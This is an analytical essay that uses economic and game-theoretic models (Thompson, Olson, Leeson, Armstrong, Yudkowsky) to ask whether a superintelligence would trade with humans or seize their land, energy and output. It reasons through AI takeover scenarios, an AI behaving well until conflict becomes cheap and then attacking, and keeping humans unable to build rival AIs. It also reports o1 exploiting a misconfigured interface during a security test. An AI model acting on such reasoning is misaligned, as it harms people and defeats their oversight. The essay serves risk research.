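Unlike horses, humans can learn to use new machines, and they can own land, shares and even the AIs that replace them. Learning to use the machines raises their pay only while the machines still require people to run them, but ownership can support them after that.

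### Living without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off. People also have income from investments, and an automated economy would produce far more to invest in. The three work for a company that is trying to automate jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction between wages and income is sound.

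Restrepo also finds that even if scarce resources drive wages down, the total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources, excluding computers, would still rise. Landowners would gain what workers lose, so humans as a group would be no poorer, provided they still owned what they own now.

Suppose feeding one person takes a plot of land that rents for $1,000 a year, and AI companies bid the rent up to $1 million. Someone who earns $20,000 a year and owns nothing can no longer afford food. The owner of such a plot can still eat as well as before, however high the rent goes, by farming it or by renting it out and buying the food grown on a similar plot. People therefore need a secure claim on the things that keep them alive, but they don't need to get richer as fast as the AI does.

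Many people own no land or shares, and would depend on transfers. These could be a small share of the new economy's output. If output grew a thousandfold, 0.1 per cent of it would match today's entire world income, although it might not buy as much food if land had become very expensive. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) discusses an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expect labour's share of income to reach zero and think a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how a higher capital share and displaced workers could affect US government debt and policy.

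These proposals mostly assume that humans own the AIs or can tax them. Smith's argument does too, and Smith worries that AI might one day demand to own its means of production. A superintelligence that owned itself would keep its profits. Humans could still rent out their land, mines and power stations, which could be extremely valuable to it. They would have to be careful not to sell, because a family that sells its farm gives up a permanent source of food for money that its descendants may run out of.

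Property rights also protect only part of what people need. Nobody owns the climate, so an AI that paid for every field and power station it used could still make the planet too hot with the heat from its computers, unless some law stopped it. And people who lived on rent from the AI would need it to keep paying for generations, even though they had no power to evict it.

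## When taking pays better than trading

Wages and rent can keep people alive only if the superintelligence pays them. It could instead take what people have, an option the theorem of comparative advantage leaves out.

### The person's 10,000 joules

The AI saves 10 joules by buying a video for two hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to make it, enough for the AI to make 500 videos. Armstrong writes in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* that the AI's absolute advantage makes taking that energy "too tempting".

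Armstrong also asks how small a chance of success the AI would accept. Suppose the person can make a hundred videos a day and the universe lasts only one day. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the person's energy, so Armstrong thinks it would try to steal that energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. That figure is too low if the attempt also ends the trade. Buying a hundred videos saves the AI 1,000 joules and a successful theft brings in a million, so stealing is better only if the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

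Even so, the AI would accept very long odds, and it would accept longer ones as it improved. If it became a thousand times more efficient at everything, a day's trade would save it 1 joule, while the person would still have a million joules to steal. It would then try to steal them at any chance of success above one in a million, unless failure carried some further penalty.

An AI would be much less tempted to steal people's energy if they sold it, as a reader of Armstrong's post suggested. If a person sold 9,000 joules for one hamburger, the AI would spend 5 joules making it and keep 8,995. Stealing the 9,000 joules would bring it only 5 more, which is hardly worth a fight. An AI may therefore have little reason to steal what people will sell at a low price. It has much more reason to take what they won't sell, including the food, land and sunlight they need to live.

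### A sliver of sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development. They argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures its light, and asks what it would lose by leaving a hole for Earth.

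Earth's radius *R* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun *D* is about 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that reaches it is

π*R*² / 4π*D*² = ¼(*R*/*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of a $170 billion fortune, which is what Yudkowsky gives for the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that isn't a reason to do it. Arnault might well spend the money on something Arnault wanted.

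An AI that wanted humans to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth alone. Because the solar system is so large, sparing humans would take very little of the AI's resources, but the AI would still have to be kind enough to do it.

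To keep Earth's sunlight through trade, humans would have to turn it into more of what the AI values than its own machines could make from the same light. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that they could. Yudkowsky compares the trade to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, the sale would fail if someone else sold cookies for less.

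The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is too low for a fixed shell, because Earth moves. The shell would have to leave open the whole band that Earth passes behind in a year. Seen from the Sun, this band is as wide as Earth, and it covers a share *R*/*D* of the shell, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is more than 90,000 times the area of the single hole, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. A swarm of separate collectors could get much closer to the smaller figure by moving aside as Earth went by, but something would have to keep managing the gap. Both figures also treat the Sun as a point. Light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, so a shell much closer to the Sun would need wider gaps.

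The correction increases the amount of energy an AI would give up by sparing Earth. But the argument depends on the AI having some use for a little more energy, however much it already has, and not on the amount being large. Yudkowsky expects the AI to have such a use partly because AI companies profit from systems that try hard. If a company built an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

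Yudkowsky's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was tested on a security exercise that required breaking into a server to retrieve a hidden piece of text. When the server failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that revealed the text. o1 was impressively persistent in finishing the task it had been given, but that is different from seeking ever more energy. A persistent model would do both if more energy always helped with its task.

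*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the argument a mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions, each of which can supply or use up resources, and assumes that the agent cares only about how the regions end up. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. Suppose the agent can get more resources out of such a region than it puts in, and the surplus lets it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. The paper proves that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is worth more to it than anything that could happen in the region.

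In the paper's simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. If it does care about that region, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and destroys most of the rest. In both cases the original arrangement is lost, even if others valued it.

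An agent in this model trades only while trade brings in more than force or any other method would. This follows almost immediately from assuming that the agent picks the best strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems aren't difficult. The model is more useful for showing that anyone who expects such an agent to spare Earth has to prove that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and on average holds another 100 million joules in living matter.

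But the model also makes taking look easy. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, and because only the final outcome counts, it doesn't mind how long it waits.

### A better trading partner

The AI could give the stolen energy to a better trading partner instead of using it itself. This matters if the AI's own time is scarce and it would still like someone else to make the videos.

Suppose the AI builds a machine that needs 100 joules to make either a hamburger or a video. The machine can make a hundred videos with the 10,000 joules that the person uses for one. If the AI still gives two hamburgers for each video, it saves 1,000 joules on those hundred videos, compared with 10 on the person's one. If the machine takes 50,000 joules to build, the extra savings cover that by the time it has made about 5,100 videos, provided the AI wants that many.

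The machine is a hundred times as efficient as the person at both jobs, so it has the same cost ratio as the person. The AI therefore gains from trading with the machine for the same reason that it gains from trading with the person. But the theorem takes the traders as given, so it doesn't imply that the AI should keep the person if replacing them with the machine would bring it more.

Replacing humans as trading partners could be difficult. A new partner as capable as the AI might become a rival, and an early AI would have to build machines to replace people who already know their jobs and can look after themselves. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but weaker reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep trading with humans forever, since a machine built for a narrow task needn't be capable enough to threaten anyone.

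### How much a fight has to gain

A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration with invented numbers, combines these considerations. Suppose trade with humans is worth *g* to the AI per period, and the humans' resources would be worth *r* per period if the AI used them itself or gave them to a replacement. Taking the resources has a one-off conflict cost *K*, which includes building any replacement. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain next period relative to the same gain now.

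A gain of *x* in every period, starting now, is worth *x* + *dx* + *d*²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *d*). Taking therefore beats trading when

(*r* − *g*) / (1 − *d*) > *K*.

| | Humans sell little | Humans sell most of what they have |
|---|---|---|
| Value of trade per period, *g* | 10 | 90 |
| Value of the resources per period, *r* | 100 | 100 |
| Discount factor, *d* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total gain from taking, (*r* − *g*)/(1 − *d*) | 1,800 | 200 |
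| Conflict cost, *K* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Better for the AI | Taking | Trading |

In the second case, the AI already gets most of the benefit by paying, so a war would gain it little as long as it is fairly impatient. If *d* rises to 0.99, the total gain reaches 1,000 and the AI is indifferent between paying and taking. If *d* is any higher, it takes. Whenever *r* is greater than *g*, a patient enough AI prefers taking, because it bears the losses from conflict only once and receives the extra income indefinitely. Taking is never worthwhile if *g* is greater than *r*, however patient the AI is.

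Patience can harm cooperation, although people usually expect it to help. It helps when future business is worth more than what cheating brings in, since someone who cheats today may lose that business. It also matters in models where a ruler holds back because its subjects keep producing. But in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model conflict over time and show that the parties waste more when they value the future more, when their resources could grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. All three conditions seem likely with a superintelligence.

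The conflict cost also changes over time. An AI in the second column might trade honestly for years while it grows stronger, then attack once *K* falls below 200. Its good behaviour until then would be little evidence of what it would do later. It also couldn't reassure people by promising restraint, since they couldn't enforce the promise. People who foresaw this might attack first, while they still had a chance of winning.

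### Settlers and Native Americans

During European colonisation, a stronger group could either buy or seize what a weaker group had. Yudkowsky cites this example, noting that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. Europeans still profited from that labour through the fur trade, and the US government bought a great deal of land by treaty before it turned mostly to force.

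Anderson and McChesney (1994) try to explain this change in *Raid or Trade?*. In their model, each side compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by negotiating. Fighting destroys things one side could have kept, so both usually do better with a settlement. Negotiation breaks down when the losses from fighting shrink or agreement gets harder to reach. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the same reasoning to raiding among tribes, so the model isn't limited to very unequal opponents.

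The evidence includes counts of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, quoting a newspaper column on the research, gives the pattern:

| Period | Treaties and battles |
|---|---|
| 1790 to 1840 | Far more treaties than battles in each decade |
| The next three decades | More battles than treaties |
| After the army's expansion in the Civil War | Battles soared and treaties ceased |

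*Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830.

One explanation is that deals became harder to make. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, eastern tribes were mainly farmers with clear land rights that other tribes recognised, so a buyer knew whom to pay. The Plains tribes followed the bison, and it was much less clear who could sell what.

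Fighting also became less of a burden for the people who wanted the land. Early settlers generally had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Once there was a large standing army, they could get the land while taxpayers paid for the war and soldiers fought it. The army also gave officers a career interest in war. In 1866 General William Tecumseh Sherman complained that he didn't see how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war". More battles took place in the years after the Civil War than in any other period.

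The timing fits this explanation but can't prove it, because railways, a growing settler population and the destruction of the bison all changed the frontier in the same decades. Treaty counts from before and after 1871 also aren't directly comparable, because Congress ended treaty-making with tribes that year, though the government went on making agreements under other names.

Contact didn't always lead to fighting, even in the later period. Christianity Today's *Don't Circle the Wagons* (2007), a review of a history of the overland trails, reports that Native Americans killed 362 emigrants between 1840 and 1860, about 18 a year, while whites killed 426 Native Americans. Attacks on wagon trains became more common later, as the tribes saw settlers using up resources and the army attacked more often. Many emigrants were only passing through, which gave both sides less to fight over. This fits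 the inequality, which implies that people are safer around those who don't want their land.

Counting every treaty as a trade would include some that weren't free exchanges. In 1835 a small faction of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the south-east. Most Cherokees opposed it, and the army drove them out three years later.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, therefore reject the sharp choice between raiding and trading. In their game, settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and cutting off access to food. The Indigenous group then decides how strongly to resist. Next, the settlers offer a payment for the land, and if the group refuses, the two sides fight a war that either might win.

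The settlers use violence even when they pay for land, because it lowers the price. Suppose a group values its land at 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of keeping it in a war. Leaving aside the harm the war would do, the group should refuse any payment it values at less than 60. If the settlers weaken it until its chance of winning is 10 per cent, it should accept 10. Accepting 10 is still better for the group than war, but much worse than being left alone.

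Wood (1992) studied the treaties themselves in *The elasticity of force* and similarly found that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. Tribes couldn't look for a better offer either. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo point out that the United States kept both private settlers and rival European powers from bidding, partly through the Supreme Court's ruling in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. A single superintelligence would also be the only buyer, whereas several competing AIs might have to pay more.

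Even a completed sale offered limited protection to a seller who couldn't enforce payment. The Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal policy that draws on Anderson and McChesney, says the government then failed to pay as agreed. After a crop failure in 1862, the Santee tried to retake the land and lost a short war.

This history partly supports the case for coexistence, because decades of negotiation between unequal groups suggest that expensive fighting encourages trade. But it also suggests that trade can end when fighting becomes cheap, and that the stronger side can use force to set the price long before then. Native Americans also had some protection that humans might not have against a misaligned AI. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that activism that makes resistance easier reduces settler violence and raises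 the payment. Some of those activists came from the settlers' own society, whereas a strictly misaligned AI would have no citizens to object on humanity's behalf.

### What could make taking a bad deal

The inequality assumes that the AI wins and captures everything intact. Suppose instead that it wins with probability *p*, that a share *s* of the resources survives the fighting, and that it gets nothing if it loses. Taking then beats trading when

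(*psr* − *g*) / (1 − *d*) > *K*.

If *r* is 100, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and 60 per cent of the resources would survive, then the expected gain from attacking is 48 per period. If trade is worth 50, the AI should trade, however patient it is and even if the fighting itself uses no resources. With a 99 per cent chance of winning and 95 per cent of the resources surviving, the expected gain from attacking rises to about 94, and a patient AI would attack.

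Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI that could plausibly beat humanity has less motive to try if it isn't confident of winning. Its choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with both victory and defeat. Shulman suggests building AIs whose wants people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that leave an AI with less to gain by fighting. These measures are promising for systems near the human level, but a superintelligence's chance of winning is presumably much higher.

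Armstrong argues that countries rarely invade each other partly because most of a country's value is in its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild, and its people, whom it would have to win over. Governments also tend to avoid risk and answer to their citizens, and few plan millions of years ahead. Little of this applies to a superintelligence. An early AI that relied on human factories and power stations would have good reason not to wreck them, but one that could build its own would lose little by destroying them, because the land, ore and sunlight would remain.

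Defenders can reply that even a small loss from conflict would deter an attack if it exceeded the gain. The United States could occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but doesn't, because an occupation would be more trouble than it's worth. Whether humanity would be similarly safe depends on *K* and *r*. Pessimists expect *K* to be tiny, because they think a superintelligence could kill people with engineered diseases or microscopic machines before anyone organised a response. They also expect *r* to be large, since almost any big project needs land and energy. They could be wrong about either, but as in the mosquito example, progress would make the fight easier without making the land less valuable.

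Space is the most appealing alternative to a fight. It has far more energy and raw material than Earth, nobody lives there to resist, and computers in orbit can shed heat without warming Earth. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that an AI can use space and still come back for Earth. If it has a limited number of robots at first, it might reasonably send them to the asteroids before using any in a war. That would give people time, but as the AI's industry grew, a war would take a shrinking share of its resources.

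The AI would also have to start on Earth, where the mines, factories and launch sites are. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a much bigger danger than a Dyson shell, because an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat without attacking anyone. Waste heat alone could cause that damage. If machines released heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, roughly 60 times what human energy use releases now, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C. If that heat output doubled five more times, the warming would be about 20°C.

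The commenter guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year, and that the AI would lose only a minuscule share of the resources it could eventually reach. On that estimate, even slight concern for people would probably be enough to save them. An AI with no concern at all would accept the delay only if it expected to gain more from living humans than it would lose by waiting a month.

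## Economic models in which a much stronger AI holds back

Kings and warlords have often been strong enough to take everything their subjects owned, but most of them settled for a share. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026), Thompson argues that a superintelligence might do the same. The paper works through four games in which humans produce zinc and the AI wants it. Zinc can stand for anything people have, such as labour or raw materials. In the first game, humans have a government that can punish the AI, and their position weakens with each later game.

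*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed Thompson's paper as a contribution to a literature that still has to be built. The blog had promised to share serious models of AI doom and complained that the people predicting doom weren't supplying them. Thompson's model is serious but mostly optimistic, and nearly all of its optimism depends on one assumption about what humans are worth to the AI.

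### Punishing an AI that steals

In the first game, the AI can buy zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans decide whether to punish it. The AI gains most if it steals and goes unpunished, gains less if it trades, and loses if it is punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. But humans will punish a theft only if punishing it hurts them less than tolerating it.

Suppose an AI's theft of zinc does 50 units of harm. If humans would lose 20 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and the AI, foreseeing this, will buy the zinc instead. If punishing it means switching off half the power grid and losing 80, they will put up with the theft. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stamping it out would take too much effort.

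An AI could exploit that tolerance. If humans lose 20 each time they punish the AI, it could steal 19 at a time and take 190 over ten thefts. People might punish an early theft at a loss to discourage the rest, but Thompson's game has only one round and leaves this out.

Thompson intends this game for an AI of moderate power. An AI that could evade or undo any punishment would steal in a single encounter, and the remaining games model that kind of AI.

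### Leaving for a rival

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents, who can move to wherever the taxes and services suit them best. Thompson applies this idea to theft, in a model where several equally strong AIs each control an area and none can take anything from another's area. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never come back. A patient AI would rather "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

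This works only if the rival takes less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc, be kinder, or be better at stealing. Humans could hardly count on any of these. A more reliable reason to expect restraint is that rival AIs should be willing to compete for newcomers if each one produces more than they use up. But the AIs could also agree not to compete, and Thompson accepts that this would leave people with nowhere to go.

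People who leave can take their skills and some of their tools with them, but not a mine, a river or a field. Their departure hurts a local AI that wants their work but benefits one that wants their land, so threatening to leave gives the second kind of AI no reason to hold back.

The AI may also be more mobile than the people fleeing from it. Leeson (2007) points out in *Trading with Bandits* that refusing to deal with a violent stranger works when the stranger stays put and the victims can move, but if the victims can't move, the stranger returns and robs them again. An AI could send copies of itself anywhere with computers, so only the strength of its rivals would keep it from following refugees.

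### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

The third game has a single dominant AI and no escape. Thompson's reasoning here comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) tries to explain why people in 1920s China seem to have preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily year after year, to the bandit White Wolf, who robbed people and moved on.

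A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by leaving people enough to give them a reason to keep producing. Olson calls this ruler's stake in what the subjects produce an "encompassing interest". Such a ruler is more like a rancher who protects the cattle and gives them water than a wolf preying on elk.

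The AI in Thompson's model can trade, tax people every period, or take everything. If it takes everything, it gets *S* once, but people then have little reason to produce, so it gets only *s* in each later period. If it taxes them, it gets *T* every period. As before, *d* is its discount factor.

Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

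*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*. Rearranged, this is *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, so the AI taxes when

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes when *d* is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. The same condition determines whether the AI in the second game skims, where *s* is what it gets after people have left.

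Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily. It has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so most of its existence lies in the future. But Olson says that a ruler who expects to last only a year should seize any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. An AI would be in a similar position if it expected a rival to overrun it or its developers to replace it with a newer model, however long it could in principle survive.

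Researchers including Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley have suggested that AIs with short-term interests would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson thinks giving AIs such interests could backfire, because a powerful AI with a low *d* would take everything at once.

### When the land is worth more without the people

In the example, *s* is only 5 because the AI depends on people to produce the zinc. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI runs the mines with robots and covers the farmland with solar panels, and gets 40 per period. The condition then requires *d* to be at least 70/60, or about 1.17. Since *d* is always below 1, the condition fails however patient the AI is.

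| Discount factor *d* | Value of taxing | Value of taking, *s* = 5 | Value of taking, *s* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 140 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 | 214 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 195 | 860 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 4,060 |

A more patient AI has more reason to tax when *s* is 5, but more reason to take when *s* is 40. At 40, the advantage of taking grows from 80 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 1,060 at 0.99.

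Thompson's model excludes the last column by assuming that *T* is greater than *s*. This puts the threshold for *d* below 1, so a sufficiently patient AI always taxes. Thompson justifies a low *s* by saying that people who have lost everything produce less. That is reasonable if only people can use the resources, as was the case for Feng, but it leaves out what the AI could do with the resources itself.

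Thompson supports this part of the argument in a footnote, where he says that a superintelligence would probably value human output because of comparative advantage. Its processing power might have better uses than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering, so it would do better to let people make the zinc and then tax them.

The footnote gives the AI a reason to save its processing power, but it doesn't compare leaving people on the land with using the land for something else, which is the comparison between *T* and *s*. The encompassing interest was supposed to protect humans even from an AI that would rather take than trade. But that protection depends on comparative advantage, which can't show that the AI gains more by leaving people on the land.

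Thompson concludes that full-scale predation happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. But in the example with *s* at 40, the AI takes everything even though patience hasn't failed. For the AI to hold back, people must also produce more for it than it could get from their resources without them.

That could be true only for a while. If *s* started at 5 and grew by 5 per cent a year as the AI's machines improved, while *T* stayed at 30, *s* would overtake *T* after about 37 years.

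The table leaves out the resources a fight would use up. Once these are included, greater patience can lead the AI to take everything instead of taxing. Suppose that taking everything uses up 100 units, as much as the first haul brings in. If *s* is 5, the AI taxes at any discount factor. If *s* is 40, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 taxes, because taking is worth 40 and taxing is worth 60. With a discount factor of 0.95, it takes everything, because taking is worth 760 and taxing is worth 600.

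A patient AI gives more weight to later income, so it favours whichever choice brings in more later. Patience therefore protects people when their continued work is the better source of income, but endangers them when their land is, which is why it worked against them in the comparison of trade with conflict. Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs also depends on which source is better, and in this last example the short-sighted AI is the one that lets people live.

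### Tribute

The AI never buys anything in the second or third game, because it would have to pay and so would gain less than by skimming or taxing. Thompson calls taxation a kind of theft in which "Humans get nothing in return." So even where the model predicts restraint, humans survive but are worse off than if the AI had left them alone, rather than benefiting from trade as the comparative-advantage argument predicts.

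In Olson's model, subjects gain from having a ruler because the alternative is anarchy. Humanity today already has governments, courts and farms, so a superintelligence that taxed people would be an improvement only if the alternative were several superintelligences plundering them in turn.

Olson's ruler keeps raising taxes until a further rise would bring in less. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 40 per cent collects 24 units, 50 per cent collects 25 and 60 per cent collects 24, so the ruler chooses 50 per cent. People then produce 50 units and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have without the tax.

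The ruler also spends on its subjects because it gets a share of the extra output that results. If it takes a third of their output, it will spend one more unit on them as long as that raises output by at least three. An AI taking the same share would spend 10 units on clean water if output rose by 30, but not if it rose by 20, however many lives the water saved. It would have no direct reason to feed people too old or too ill to work, though it might do so if letting them die made their relatives work less.

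In these models, the AI has a reason to hold back only if humans produce a surplus it can take. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. Advanced machines could also eliminate the surplus by making a day's human work worth less than a day's food. The AI would then have nothing to tax and would lose resources on every person it kept alive.

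A ruler may also hold its subjects back on purpose. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, doubts that the evidence supports the view that rulers with a bigger stake or a longer view do more to promote development. In the model, public investment such as roads makes people more productive but also makes it easier for outsiders to take power, so rulers invest less than would be best for the economy.

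If an AI takes 40 per cent of what people produce, spending 10 units on schools that raise output by 40 would bring it 16 more units, a net gain of 6. But if the schools also add one chance in a thousand that people will build a rival AI and overthrow it, and staying in control is worth 10,000 units to it, the expected loss is 10 and it won't build them. An AI that cared only about the next few years might value control at 1,000 units. Its expected loss would then be 1, so it would build the schools.

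A longer view can therefore make a ruler worse. Robinson finds that natural resources can too, because they make power more valuable without raising the return on investing in people. An AI with all of Earth's ore and sunlight to protect might want its subjects healthy enough to mine zinc but unable to make computer chips. If nobody could ever threaten the AI, it would lose this motive to keep them weak, and Olson's more benign reasoning would apply again.

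Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and thinks the model covers this case because a slave-owner also holds a claim on someone's output without paying the market price. A patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education wherever this increased the total it could extract, and would have no reason for cruelty that reduced output.

That leaves room for a lot of cruelty. On most Caribbean sugar plantations, more enslaved people died than were born, and the owners bought more captives to replace them. Replacements were cheap enough that working people to death was profitable. A superintelligence that could replace people with machines might treat them no better. Even a gentler owner would keep only the people whose work covered their upkeep, which might be far fewer than eight billion.

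Thompson also suggests that a ruler might limit its own power to encourage people to produce more. It could announce a fixed tax schedule, promise due process before taking anything, or cap its share. If people believed the ruler, they would invest more and it would have more to tax. Olson is sceptical of such promises, because a ruler with absolute power can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. People who knew this would still produce something but would be reluctant to build anything the AI might later seize.

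This kind of domination counts as coexistence if the word means only that humans and the AI both continue to exist. But few people who expect a superintelligence to coexist with humanity seem to have domination in mind.

### Being paid in advance

In the fourth game, the AI has one chance to take from humans and no stake in what they do afterwards. Thompson gives the example of many AIs, each with only a weak claim to the zinc. Such an AI seems certain to steal, but Thompson uses Leeson's history of trade in west central Africa to suggest how theft could be avoided.

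In the late nineteenth century, caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled from the Angolan coast into the interior to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns, and the villagers couldn't chase them back to the coast, so robbing a village was often easier than buying from it. Yet by the end of the century, producers in the interior supplied close to $4 million a year of Angola's exports.

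Leeson attributes this partly to credit. Villagers kept little in stock worth stealing, because they left the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a trader had paid for them. The trader might then wait months or years for delivery. A trader who was owed ivory had good reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

In Thompson's version, humans first decide whether to produce a surplus or just enough to live on. The AI then steals, trades or ignores them. The payoffs to the AI might look like this:

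| Humans produce | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Just enough to live on | 5 | 20, after a wait | 12 |

The AI steals any surplus. Humans foresee this and produce just enough to live on. This doesn't require an organised strike, because anyone who produced a surplus would lose it. The AI can then pay for zinc that humans haven't made yet, and does so if its discount factor for the wait is at least 12/20, or 0.6. A less patient AI ignores them.

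This is the only one of the three games with an overwhelmingly strong AI in which humans get paid. A patient AI gives them their best outcome in this game, whereas the best they can get in the third game, under a single AI with an encompassing interest, is to pay tax. The payoffs therefore don't support Thompson's claim that humans are worse off here than in the third game.

But the AI can still take things that already exist. Even people who live on the bare minimum occupy land and have metal in their buildings. If the land and metal were worth 40 to the AI, it would gain more by stealing them than by trading with the people or ignoring them. Thompson assumes that there is too little to steal to be worth the AI's attention, which is the same assumption as the low *s* in the third game.

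Leeson's history has the same weak point. Credit did little to protect villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock, because they couldn't leave these uncollected until a buyer had paid. Travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when traders came largely for slaves, but mentioned it often in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola. The evidence is far from complete, coming from about 20 European travellers, but it fits this explanation. Ivory and rubber were safe because the caravans needed villagers to collect them. A superintelligence that could do its own collecting wouldn't have to wait for humans to do it.

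Other details of the African trade would be hard to reproduce. The traders paid in alcohol, cloth and tobacco, most of which the villagers soon used up, so there was little to take back. An AI could likewise pay in food or medicine, but people who accepted land or machines couldn't be sure of keeping them. Leeson thinks caravans seldom stole goods that villagers had collected for another caravan, partly because they didn't know when the goods would be ready, but a superintelligence with satellites would know.

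It's also less clear than Thompson suggests that humans would keep their side of the bargain. Thompson assumes that people paid in advance gain the same amount whether or not they then do the work, apart from what the AI seizes as punishment if they don't. But people who don't work also avoid the burden of working. If the advance is worth 10 and the work is a burden of 4, people who keep their promise end up with 6. If they break it and the AI can seize only 3, they end up with 7. The AI would need a harsher punishment to make them work, and the harsher it was, the more the arrangement would resemble forced labour.

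The price could also be low. Leeson expects that a caravan with no competitors could have left villagers barely better off than they would have been without trade. Where traders competed, villagers could be choosy, and one European complained that people who already had plenty of cloth either wouldn't sell or asked too much. Competition between AIs would help humans in the same way if the AIs bid against each other instead of robbing each other's suppliers.

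Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a by-product, for example by polluting the air. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm was worse. But they may be unable to pay, because by assumption this AI has no use for what they produce. They might still have land or energy that it wanted, but they need those to survive.

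### An AI that doesn't trust its own helpers

Thompson assumes that the AI is stronger than humans. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans argues that an AI might not choose to become that strong, because it would face the same problem controlling a more powerful AI that humans face controlling it. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2026.

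Gans starts by putting Bostrom's paperclip story in economic terms. He uses what economists call a jungle economy, in which the strong take from the weak. People differ in strength, and an AI that wants paperclips starts out weaker than all of them. It can spend resources on becoming stronger and then take what weaker people have. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it has everything.

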